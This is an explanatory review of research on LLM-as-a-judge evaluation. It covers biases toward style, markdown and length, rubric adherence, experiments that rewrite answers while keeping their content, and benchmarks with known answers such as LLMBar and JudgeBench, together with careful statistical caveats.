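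The study compared the rankings of eight leading models on four benchmarks to see whether judges' rankings agree with more objective measures. LiveBench and HELM mostly use questions with known answers, unlike Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
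| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The judge's ranking was closer to the human ranking than to either objective ranking, which fits the idea that judges and voters share tastes. The voters' ranking was also closer to the objective rankings than the judge's was. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the order of the lower correlations could easily be due to chance.

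Training results from the same study support a similar conclusion. After preference training, which teaches a model to write answers that people or other models prefer, one version of Llama-3-8B rose from 18.0 to 40.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto, while its average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. It improved on safety (from 43.9 to 48.9) and slightly on following instructions, so the higher judge's score had some basis, but it did not reflect the loss of knowledge.

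### Whether verdicts follow the rubric

If a judge scores five criteria and then gives an overall verdict, one would expect the verdict to follow from the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard-Auto with the same five criteria. They fitted a regression to each judge's scores:

overall = β₀ + β₁·correctness + β₂·completeness + β₃·safety + β₄·conciseness + β₅·style + error

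They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, to allow for criteria that matter more in combination. The share of variance that the better version explains is the judge's "schematic adherence". The rest is variation in the verdicts that the judge's own scores don't account for:

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
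| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues interpret high unexplained variance as a failure to follow the rubric. That is probably right in part, but the prompt also included an instruction to weight each criterion according to the question. The regression uses the same weights for every question, so it would leave some variance unexplained even for a judge that rightly stressed correctness for mathematics and style for poetry.

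Technical failures may also have inflated the figures for DeepSeek-R1-32B. When the software could not extract a score from a judge's reply, it recorded a tie. This happened for about 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores, depending on the set-up, and for only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. If the software could read a verdict but not the scores before it, the verdict would seem not to depend on the judge's own scores. None of these judges is a current model, so the figures are weak evidence about today's best ones.

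Feuer and colleagues also measured discriminant validity, here meaning whether the five criteria yield distinct information. Their index averages three components:

- Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the questions rank chatbots on the same criterion.
- The cross-loading ratio, which divides a criterion's loading on its own factor by its largest loading on any other.
- The heterotrait–monotrait ratio, which divides the typical correlation between different criteria by the typical correlation within a criterion. This one counts against the benchmark when it is high.

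Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so a separate score for correctness added little to the score for style. One reason may be that the chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to a model with 125 million parameters, which is weak enough to come last on almost any criterion. Chatbots that were equally fluent but differed in accuracy would better test whether a judge can tell accuracy from fluency.

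These problems are not visible in the final ranking. After the benchmark converted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into ratings, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. Averaging over hundreds of questions legitimately removes random errors, but it does not remove any consistent preference for style. The 99.8% is also weak evidence because, if each chatbot counts as one data point, the regression had six adjustable numbers and only about a dozen points, so it would have fitted well in any case.

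### What fitted weights can and cannot show

Fitted weights can predict most of a judge's verdicts. They can also show that one judge consistently gives more weight to empathy than another does, and help a developer see that a judge's priorities differ from those of the users. *JudgeProfile* states that these weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation.

Statistical studies can't reliably show which feature caused a verdict. Verbosity, elaboration and level of detail usually go together, and if two attributes always coincided, the verdicts would be the same whichever one the judge responded to. The split of weight between them would then depend on the mathematics of the fitting method rather than on the judge. A large weight on correctness is also hard to interpret, because it reflects the judge's own assessment of what is correct. A judge that mistook polish for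 correctness would have a large weight on correctness and might have almost none on formatting.

The model also assumes that each attribute matters equally for every question in the data and that the effects add up. But a judge may ignore style whenever it detects an error. The team also trained four judges directly on all the labels, and three of them reached higher agreement this way than with new weights. These three may have learned something that fixed weights can't express, but the experiment doesn't establish what.

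Verdicts, and weights fitted to them, also cannot show what information the judge had. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, recovered the right label 84.6% of the time without any change to the models.

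Some of that success came from surface clues, since a probe can learn that the less attractive answer tends to be right on this benchmark. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of features such as length and position, accuracy fell to 68.6%, still well above the 50.7% they got with shuffled labels. The judges therefore apparently had information about the better answer that their verdicts did not reflect. A regression on those verdicts would have shown a strong preference for surface appeal, and a reader could easily have concluded that the judges could not recognise the better answer. On two other tasks, where judges scored single answers against a rubric, the probe did no better than the judges' own scores.

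## Experiments that change presentation and keep the content fixed

An experimenter can measure the effect of presentation by changing only how an answer is presented and having the judge assess both versions. The question, the competing answer and the judge's prompt stay the same, so if the verdicts differ by more than chance, the new presentation caused the difference. Regressions on existing answers can't easily separate effects in this way, for example the effect of an answer's length from the effect of what it explains.

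The padded lists in the MT-Bench study were a small experiment of this kind. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) states the rule behind such tests for judges that score one answer at a time. If x is the judge's input, s(x) is the score, and T is a rewrite that preserves the answer's facts and logical structure, an unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E is the average over many trials. A judge may score the same text differently on two runs, so a single changed score proves little.

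### Checking that the content stayed the same

The argument fails if the rewrite also changes the content. Researchers usually have a language model write the new version under strict instructions. The lengthening prompt in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) requires the added sentences to be relevant but redundant, with no new information or change of style. But a model may not follow these instructions. When lengthening the answer about Jupiter's day, it could easily add new information, such as that Jupiter is made mostly of gas.

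Changes in certainty are harder to notice. A rewrite that turns "may cause" into "causes" makes a different claim, even if every other word stays the same. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text, for example when they turn a scientific finding into a newspaper sentence or paraphrase a radiology report. Human annotators and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain.

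Annotators can check whether the two versions have the same content before anyone looks at the judge's verdicts. A neutral paraphrase shows how much scores change when only the wording changes. Running the judge twice on the same text shows how often its verdict changes by chance. If the content can't be held constant, researchers can measure it in each version and account for the differences.

### Errors that raters miss in confident answers

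In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it, which matters because preference labels come from people. They had five chatbots write 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the chatbot to sound uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or authoritative, "as if you are very knowledgeable". Other instructions asked for simple words or technical language, and some answers had no such instruction.

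One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another rated overall quality, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. The three researchers carefully checked a subset of about 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of answers with an error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Request misrepresented, crowdworkers | Request misrepresented, researchers |
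|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers found more than half of the factual errors in cautious answers but only about a tenth of those in assertive ones, assuming that every error they marked was real. They were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay of just over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for several kinds of error.

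The researchers' own figures are rough. Their percentages for factual errors match 12 errors in 59 answers, 6 in 48 and 14 in 57, so the differences between tones could be due to chance. They also knew the hypothesis and could see how assertive each answer was. Still, crowdworkers marked three times as many factual errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, and the researchers' counts provide no evidence that the cautious answers were worse.

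The content was not strictly fixed in this experiment. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one chatbot normally suggested putting the berries in a jar with cinnamon and cloves. When told to be assertive, it suggested boiling them with sugar and water, and when told to be cautious, it explained how to make ordinary gin instead. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues dealt with this by comparing crowdworkers' and researchers' judgements of answers with the same tone. The comparison is still useful, but tone may not explain the whole gap between the two groups. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they may also have been easier to check.

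Like hedging, assertiveness is presentation when raters look for factual errors, but part of the message when they rate overall quality. In this experiment, however, the hidden instructions set the tone regardless of how likely the chatbot was to be right, so a reader who trusted the assertive answers more would have gained nothing and may have ended up with more errors.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that people may rate answers higher for an assertive tone, or may perceive good answers as more assertive.

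An earlier part of the study measured how much different errors lower an overall rating. Crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 answers, and a different group rated the same answers from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated each error's effect on the rating with a Lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the request did. Four kinds of error had zero weight, but these appeared in fewer than 1% of answers.

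The low weight on factual errors may understate how much people care about them. The error marks came from crowdworkers, who missed most factual errors in the later experiment, and inaccurate marks make any real effect look smaller. Crowdworkers' chance-corrected agreement was also lower for factual errors (0.64) than for refusals (0.94).

The researchers sometimes inserted an answer to a different question as an attention check. Crowdworkers rated it lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked these answers as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the question. Their poor overall impression apparently influenced their judgement of the facts.

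### Markdown, padding and cut-off answers

In *Judging the Judges*, Sadman Kabir Soumik tested five LLM judges on 375 pairs of answers. In 100 pairs, one answer was in markdown and the other gave the same content in plain prose, and each pair appeared in both orders. Another 50 pairs had two identical answers, 50 had a short answer and a padded version of it, and 25 had a full answer and a version of it cut to about 40% of its length. The other 150 pairs had answers from different models, so their content was not fixed.

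For the pairs with equal content, the correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is

b = (share of verdicts for the feature) − (share of verdicts against it)

so a judge that always picks markdown scores +1, and one that always picks prose scores −1. A score of 0.76 could mean choosing markdown 88% of the time and prose 12%. These are the results with a simple prompt:

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Chose the full answer over the cut one |
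|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o chose the complete answer but did not favour padding, which suggests that they responded to completeness and not just to length. For the other three judges, a preference for longer answers could explain both results. The negative scores are small, since −0.12 on 50 pairs means a difference of six verdicts. The expansions also may not have been pure padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them to add "detail and elaboration" but no new facts, and in 16 of the 50 pairs the expanded version was shorter than the original.

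On identical answers, no judge's bias towards either position exceeded 0.04. This doesn't rule out an effect of order, because two identical texts are easy to recognise as a tie, and a judge that favours the first answer as often as the second has a net score of zero. On 400 real pairs from MT-Bench, GPT-4o declared 14 ties when it saw each pair once, and 83 when it saw each pair in both orders and changed verdicts counted as ties. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and all five judges are now well behind the best models.

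The preference for markdown depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
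| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

GPT-4o's overall score of 0.10 looks almost neutral only because it prefers markdown in some topics and prose in others, and these preferences partly cancel out. Each figure is based on just ten questions in two orders.

*Judging the Judges* suggests that the judges may be responding to a real advantage in readability, because headings, lists and code blocks are more useful in a technical answer than in a story. A long calculation, for example, may well be easier to check if every step has its own line. The small human study described earlier provides some evidence against this explanation. Its two participants, one of them Soumik, chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. But thirty pairs are too few to tell whether people share the judges' strong preference for markdown in mathematics.

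### When bias reduction raises agreement

Soumik found that methods for reducing judges' biases sometimes substantially raised their agreement with people. If those biases had been increasing agreement, the methods should have lowered it. The most successful method had the judge reason step by step, score five criteria and see each pair in both orders, and counted a changed verdict as a tie. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the votes in the MT-Bench sample from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest in the study.

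The method did not consistently reduce the judges' preferences for markdown and length, though:

| Judge | Agreement with people, ties counted | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | +0.68 → +0.73 | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | +0.40 → +0.35 | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | +0.76 → +0.74 | +0.40 → +0.32 |

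Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most agreement while its preferences for markdown and for longer answers both increased, so the gain can't have come from removing those preferences. Part of Llama's gain may come from ties. Llama returned 14 ties with the simple prompt and 80 with the combined method, and 97 of the 400 human labels were ties. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better and so a tie is always wrong, the combined method lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%.

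Step-by-step reasoning by itself is a better counterexample. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and raised its agreement with people from 58.0% to 65.2%. So a judge can become less biased and agree more with people, perhaps because it reads the answers more carefully. Reasoning also reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60, but agreement stayed almost the same, at 66.0% and 66.2%, so the reduction in bias could not be detected from agreement alone.

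### Verdicts that reverse after a rewrite

In the workshop version of *Auditing the Judge*, a team from Microsoft and Yonsei University looked for biases without starting from a fixed list. The team used cases where people and an LLM judge disagreed to identify features that might have swayed the judge. To measure how strongly each feature affected the judge, the team took cases where people and the judge agreed, modified the text and checked whether the verdict changed.

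The team published a preprint on 24 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, it drew on 1,830 unanimous mismatches between people and models from five public datasets. These are the average reversal rates for the five features it compared:

| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
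| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The average across all five is about 16%. The 28.6% in the article's subheading is the figure for lists alone. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, changed 39.4% of its verdicts after a list rewrite and 36.6% in a separate test that changed the length of an answer.

If the preprint kept the workshop design, GPT-4o had agreed with people on every one of these cases before the rewrite. It would then have scored 100% on an agreement benchmark made up of the original answers, even though rewriting the answers as lists changed two in five of its verdicts.

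Some of the features may involve content as well as presentation. An answer that focuses on implementation probably gives different advice from one that explains a principle, and turning an answer into a "comprehensive" list may add items. If so, the judge would sometimes be correct to reverse its verdict. The reversal rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge would reverse its verdict after a neutral paraphrase.

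Looking for biases in disagreements may also miss tastes that people and the judge share. If both favour long answers, this will rarely cause them to disagree. The method is well suited to finding tastes that judges have and people don't. *Auditing the Judge* also proposes estimating each feature's effect by regression and subtracting it from the judge's preference. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts that bias had caused.

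### One scientific idea in fifteen versions

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) changed presentation and content separately. They took 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 write versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, by making the idea wordier, more confident or more visionary, or by stressing its novelty or its applications. Others changed the content by removing substance, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful detail. Mixed versions changed both, and included a hollow idea with grand claims and a flawed one in confident language. Each idea had 15 versions in total, including the original, a paraphrase and a plain version.

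LLM judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They scored without background literature, with papers from the same field, and with papers chosen for each idea. Ji and colleagues used three measures.

The style bias index compares a styled version with the paraphrase, after subtracting the score J of the plain version from both:

SBI = average of |(J(styled) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain))|

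The plain score cancels out, so the index is the average of |J(styled) − J(paraphrase)|. It is lower when the judge scores different presentations alike. Because it uses absolute differences, random variation in the scores raises the index even if the judge has no consistent preference. Averaging the scores first, as in the rule from *Inside the Unfair Judge*, would avoid this.

The substance recognition rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the version with better content gets the higher score, for example when a plain version scores above a flawed one. The adversarial win rate (AWR) is the same share for conflict pairs. Ties count as failures in both rates.

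Four general-purpose judges had an average SBI of 0.566, an SRR of 50.4% and an AWR of 55.4%. The individual results varied enormously. These are the scores without background literature, except for OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, whose scores are with papers from the same field:

| Judge | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 76% | 75% |
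| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 2% | 1% |
| OpenReviewer | 0.078 | 0% | 0% |

OpenReviewer has the lowest style bias in the table because it gave nearly every version the same score. Ji and colleagues call this "score collapse" and warn against reading a low bias index as robustness. Llama-3.1-8B's scores varied with presentation, but it almost never scored the better idea higher. Random guessing without ties would favor the better idea 50% of the time, so the model must have given many pairs equal scores, scored the worse idea higher, or both.

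The percentages are less precise than the paper's table suggests. The table lists standard errors below 0.003, but these values match p(1 − p)/100, which is the variance of a proportion estimated from 100 pairs. The actual standard errors are the square roots of these values and can be as large as five percentage points.

Human annotators checked 240 rewrites meant to change only the presentation and found that 92.5% preserved the scientific substance. (The paper's text instead gives 93.1% of 320.) The rate was 97.5% for paraphrases but 87.5% for the version that combined visionary language with claims of novelty and usefulness. Some of the score changes for that version may therefore have been justified by changes in content.

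Clarity scores were the most sensitive to style, with an index of 1.185, followed by feasibility at 0.702. A judge should give a wordy text a lower score for clarity, so this part of the index isn't evidence of bias. The change in feasibility is more worrying, because grander language does not make an experiment easier to carry out.

Small changes in scores can affect which ideas get funding or further work. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, rewriting them changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30.

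They also tried to make the judges resist style. Prompting Qwen3.5-4B to consider the influence of style lowered its average AWR from 90.0% to 77.3%. When another language model labelled the style of each text and advised the judge how to correct for it, AWR rose to 100%, but SRR fell from 80.0% to 49.7% and SBI doubled to 1.279. The judge had probably begun to penalise persuasive packaging regardless of the idea's quality, which is enough for a perfect score on these conflict pairs because the worse idea always has the packaging. A small model trained for the labelling task did better, with an SBI of 0.380, an SRR of 89.0% and an AWR of 95.3%.

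### Sensitivity to presentation and the ability to read content

The results of these experiments are not on a common scale. A bias score of 0.76 for markdown and a reversal rate of 39.4% for lists don't show which feature has the stronger effect, because the experiments used different pairs.

When two answers have the same content, even a tiny preference for one format can decide the verdict. For example, one judge might add 0.1 points for markdown to a content score out of 10, and another might add 3. Both would choose markdown every time in equal pairs, so both would have a bias score of +1. But if the plain answer's content were one point better, the first judge would choose it and the second wouldn't. The scores in *Judging the Judges* therefore measure how consistent a preference is, and are little help in estimating how large a difference in content quality it could outweigh.

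Reversals in *Auditing the Judge* are more informative about how strongly presentation affects the judge, because the rewrite reversed an existing preference. But that preference may have been slight or a matter of taste. The conflict pairs in Ji and colleagues' study come closest to testing whether presentation can outweigh content, because the experimenters deliberately made one idea worse. RM-Bench uses a similar approach with correct and incorrect answers in several styles.

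A verdict that reverses when only the presentation changes shows that the judge is sensitive to presentation, but not that it can't assess content. A judge that uses presentation only to break ties will also reverse its verdict when two answers are equally good. Another might detect an error but give more weight to a clear layout, which would be a bad priority but not a failure to understand the content. Testing whether a judge can assess content requires pairs of answers that differ in content.

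*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured judges' sensitivity to 12 biases and their accuracy on unaltered answers. Even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several biases. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, style affected Qwen3.5-4B's scores more than it affected those of DeepSeek-V3.2 or the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.5-4B was still the best of the three at recognising substance, and it chose the better idea in 94% of the conflict pairs.

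## Benchmarks whose pairs have a known right answer

Every pair in LLMBar, JudgeBench and RM-Bench has one objectively better answer, but the benchmarks control presentation differently. In most LLMBar pairs, the worse answer tends to be more polished. In JudgeBench, both answers come from the same model and so have a similar style. In RM-Bench, every answer appears in three styles.

### LLMBar: polish on the wrong answer

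In 2023, Zeng and colleagues assembled LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which one answer does what the user asked and the other does not. The 100 "natural" pairs come from existing preference data, but the researchers edited or discarded any pair in which neither answer was objectively better. They wrote the other 319 "adversarial" pairs to mislead judges.

The largest adversarial group has 134 pairs. To make each pair, the researchers took an instruction and found a similar one in the same dataset. A weak model's answer to the original instruction served as the right answer, and a good answer to the similar instruction served as the wrong one. For example, if the user asked how to get red wine out of a carpet, the wrong answer might be an excellent guide to getting it out of a shirt. Every sentence in that guide could be true, so the judge has to notice that it answers a different question.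 This requires careful reading but no special knowledge.

For the other groups, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction (92 pairs) or an attractive but unhelpful answer (47 pairs), or the researchers wrote the pair by hand (46 pairs). They then had four ChatGPT-based judges assess each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked and corrected the remaining pairs themselves.

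Two of the paper's authors who had not worked on the pairs chose the same answer in 75 of 80 sampled cases (94%), compared with 81% agreement among MT-Bench's raters when ties are excluded. The two experts agreed on 57 of the 60 adversarial pairs in the sample, so the attractive wrong answers seldom divided careful readers.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose the right answer in 93.5% of natural pairs but averaged 73.1% across the four adversarial groups. ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat did little better than guessing on the adversarial pairs, and often worse. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same judges on 200 MT-Bench pairs where people had picked a winner, the judges scored similarly. A developer who relied on MT-Bench might therefore have chosen a cheaper judge without knowing how much worse it was at checking whether an answer follows the instruction. ChatGPT scored low partly because the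 filter removed the pairs it had judged correctly, but this doesn't explain LLaMA-2's low scores.

GPT-4's score depended heavily on the prompt. Adding a few general rules, such as to "prioritize evaluating whether the output honestly executes the instruction", raised its adversarial average from 73.1% to 80.8%. The rules contained no information about particular questions, so GPT-4 must already have been able to recognise many of the answers it had got wrong, but had apparently given more weight to other qualities. Asking it to reason step by step as well lowered the score to 76.6%, and Zeng and colleagues observed that GPT-4 often favoured the superficially better answer even more in its written reasoning. It scored 82.8% with the best combination of prompts, which had it first write its own criteria and answer.

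### Judges trained on verdicts

Some developers train small open models on large collections of verdicts so that they can judge answers without paying for a model like GPT-4. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, compared four of these fine-tuned judges with GPT-4, both on the test sets that came with them and on LLMBar. These are the results for three of them, with LLMBar's four adversarial groups averaged:

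| Judge | Own test set | GPT-4 on that set | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 84.2% | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| PandaLM-7B | 69.0% | 75.8% | 59.0% | 26.7% |
| Auto-J-13B | 53.6% | 56.9% | 70.0% | 28.3% |

The test sets differ in difficulty and scoring, so the first column can't be used to rank the three judges. But each judge scored within seven points of GPT-4 on its own test set. On the adversarial pairs, each scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 had an advantage on JudgeLM's test set because it had supplied the labels.

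A judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50%. A score of 27% means the judge usually chose the wrong answer, presumably because it favored the more polished one. PandaLM may also have inherited some of its errors. It learned from verdicts by GPT-3.5, the model behind the ChatGPT judges that Zeng and colleagues used as a filter, and a judge that imitates ChatGPT will tend to fail on pairs selected because ChatGPT failed on them.

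Huang and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model that classifies text and can't write answers. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, about one point below JudgeLM. A simple classifier can therefore learn most of what earns a high score on that test set. DeBERTa scored only 31.7% on Auto-J's test set, however. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs it averaged 40%, which is poor but better than the three judges in the table.

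### Passing LLMBar by disliking polish

The adversarial pairs can reward a bias against polish. If the wrong answer were always more polished, a judge could score 100% by always picking the less polished answer, without checking the instructions. The pattern in LLMBar isn't quite that consistent, but one reward model's scores show how well such a judge could do.

Zeng and colleagues tested a reward model from the AlpacaFarm project, trained on preferences simulated by language models. It chose the right answer in 31.1% of adversarial pairs on average. Reversing all its verdicts would raise this to 68.9%, close to GPT-4's 73.1% with the plain prompt. On the group with neighbouring instructions, the reversed model would score 82.1% and GPT-4 64.2%. The reversal would turn the model's preference for attractive answers into an aversion to them without adding any understanding of the instructions.

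The reversed model would score 32% on the natural pairs, which would reveal the reversal. A judge should therefore do well on both sets, and an improvement on the adversarial set alone is weak evidence that it judges content better. This matters most when a developer uses such pairs to train a judge or choose its prompt. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues described earlier, advice about style brought a judge to 100% on conflict pairs while it became worse at recognising substance.

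### JudgeBench: two answers by the same model

LLMBar tests whether an answer follows an instruction, and in many of its pairs both answers may be factually correct. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges can tell which of two serious attempts at a difficult problem is right. They argue that a judge should first check whether each answer follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and consider style only if these checks don't decide between the answers. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2" because it at least attempts to answer, and "Madrid" should beat both, however plainly it is written.

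The imaginary judge that uses presentation only to break ties follows this order of priorities. It is a reasonable standard for difficult factual questions, but it wouldn't suit every request. Someone who asks for a wedding toast may prefer a moving speech with a small factual error to a dull but accurate one.

To build the pairs, the researchers took questions with known answers from existing tests and had GPT-4o attempt each one several times. They kept the questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a right attempt with a wrong one. This produced 350 pairs:

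- 154 on academic knowledge, from college-level exams
- 98 on reasoning, such as logic puzzles
- 56 on mathematics, many from competitions
- 42 on programming, from coding contests

Using one model to write both answers in a pair removes most of the clues that could let a judge recognise the better model instead of the better answer. Pairs from two models would have been easier to make, but one model might make obvious mistakes, and each has its own style. Judges also tend to favour answers written by the same model as themselves.

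Some clues can remain in the pairs. While building the benchmark, Tan and colleagues found that the automatic checker had marked some correct solutions as wrong because of their format, so a judge could have identified the "wrong" answer from its formatting. They had GPT-4o-mini check the solutions too, and removed those on which it disagreed with the automatic checker. Incorrect solutions could also differ from correct ones in subtler ways, such as being longer or changing direction halfway through.

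The label depends on the final result, so an attempt that guesses the right option on a multiple-choice question counts as correct even if its reasoning is faulty. A judge that ranks careful reasoning with a slip in the last line above a lucky guess is marked wrong, although a teacher might agree with that ranking. The check is more demanding for code, because a program has to produce the right output.

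### What guessing scores on JudgeBench

The judge evaluates each pair in both orders. It gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. The chance level therefore depends on how a judge guesses.

A judge that guesses between A and B afresh in each order has to be lucky twice:

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, or 25%

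A judge that guesses independently in each order, choosing either answer or "tie" with equal probability, scores 33%, because three of the nine equally likely combinations earn credit: right and right, right and tie, and tie and right. A judge that picks one answer at random and keeps that choice in both orders scores 50%. One that always chooses the first answer scores 0%.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. That is true if GPT-4o guesses consistently, but not if it guesses afresh each time. Suppose it recognises the right answer in a share k of the pairs and guesses afresh in the others:

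k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.509

This gives k ≈ 0.35, so GPT-4o would recognise the right answer in about a third of the pairs. If its guesses always picked the same answer in both orders, the equation would be k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.509, and it would recognise the right answer in only 2% of pairs. The same score fits both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how often the verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

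The rule also affects comparisons between kinds of judge. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order can't change its verdict and its chance level is 50%. A reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3%, while the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9% when prompted to judge. Tan and colleagues conclude that training can turn a weak model into a useful specialist judge. But if the ordinary model guesses independently in each order when it doesn't know the answer, its 40.9% corresponds to about 61% accuracy in a single order. On that assumption, most of the 21-point gap comes from inconsistency between the two orders, and the reward model is hardly better at finding the right answer. A user who sees only one verdict may still value the consistency.

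### Judging and solving

On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 56.6% with a better prompt, which told it to write its own solution before comparing the answers. With the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, and o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 80.9%. When o3-mini was set to reason for less time, its score dropped to 70.6%. These results suggest that judges did well largely because they could solve the problems.

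Tan and colleagues checked this by giving four models the questions without the two answers:

| Model | Solves, all | Judges, all | Solves, maths | Judges, maths | Solves, code | Judges, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
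| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

The models rank in the same order whether they solve or judge. This is a comparison of only four models, and the percentages in the two columns aren't fully comparable, because guessing is right 10% of the time on a question with ten options and far more often when choosing between two answers. GPT-4o's solving score of about half is also unsurprising, since the researchers chose questions that it sometimes got wrong. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a judge works out its own solution and looks for the answer that matches.

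This strategy works better in mathematics than in coding. All four models were better at judging mathematics answers than at solving the problems themselves. A judge that has made a mistake in its own calculation may notice it when it sees the correct one, and final results are easy to compare. In coding, all four were better at solving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write a correct program for 88.1% of the problems but identified the correct program in only 64.3% of the pairs. Two correct programs can look completely different, so having written one is of limited help in recognising another. The judge has to trace what the given code does, which is closer to reading content than to solving the problem. However, there are only 42 coding pairs, so each one changes the score by more than two percentage points.

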